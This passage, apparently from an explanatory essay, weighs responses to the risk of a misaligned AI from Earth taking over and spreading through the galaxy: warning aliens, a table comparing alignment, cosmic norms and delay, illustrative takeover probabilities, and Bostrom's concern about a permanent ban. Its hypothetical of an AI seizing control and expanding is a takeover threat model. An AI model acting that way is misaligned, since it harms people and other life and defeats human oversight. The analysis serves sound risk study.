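The most serious objection for people on Earth is that the message might provoke an attack. Miller and Turchin reply that any civilization able to harm us almost certainly knows about us already, because Earth's air has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. But aliens couldn't tell from those signs that Earth may soon release something dangerous. The warning would give even a peaceful neighbour a reason to strike first. It might also give aliens the idea of building AI. A private group could send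 the message without anyone's permission, so a few people could take these risks on behalf of everyone.

### Compared with alignment and delay

| Approach | People on Earth | Living worlds without spaceflight | Other spacefaring civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a misaligned AI at home | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Give it better dispositions | Perhaps protected | Protected only if it cares about the weak | Less conflict |
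| Have it respect cosmic norms | Depends on the norms | Depends on the norms | Probably less conflict |
| Warn the aliens | A weak deterrent, and some danger | Not protected, because they can't hear | A few might prepare |
| Solve alignment | Protected | Depends on what humans choose | Depends on what humans choose |
| Delay superintelligence | Protected while the delay lasts | Protected while the delay lasts | Protected while the delay lasts |

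With the earlier made-up chances of 10% for a takeover and 50% for the AI spreading afterwards, the chance of a misaligned expansion is 5%. Alignment work that cut the chance of takeover to 9% would lower this to 4.5%, and so would Plan B work that cut the chance of spreading to 45%. Both would help aliens equally, but only the alignment work would make people safer, so Plan B work would have to be considerably easier to be worth choosing instead. Finnveden regards all his backup plans as much worse than successful alignment. He also thinks that studying how training shapes an AI's character could help with alignment, so the two kinds of work don't always compete.

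At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a ten-year delay would put only 30 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. If the delay lowered the chance of a misaligned expansion by even a hundredth of a percentage point, it would prevent a misaligned AI from taking over two million galaxies, on average.

Bostrom worries more about a delay that never ends than about the galaxies lost by delaying. If a leading developer paused for six months to check its safety work, competitors would eventually catch up, so the pause would probably end. A worldwide ban of the same length might become permanent as public support for it grew and the agencies enforcing it gained power. He thinks the host might dislike such a ban because it may want a cooperative superintelligence in our region.

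A permanent ban would reduce the danger to alien life, since no AI would ever come from Earth. Alien life would lose only whatever help a kind civilization from Earth might have given it. People alive now would lose more from waiting, because about 60 million die each year and an aligned AI might be able to save some of them.
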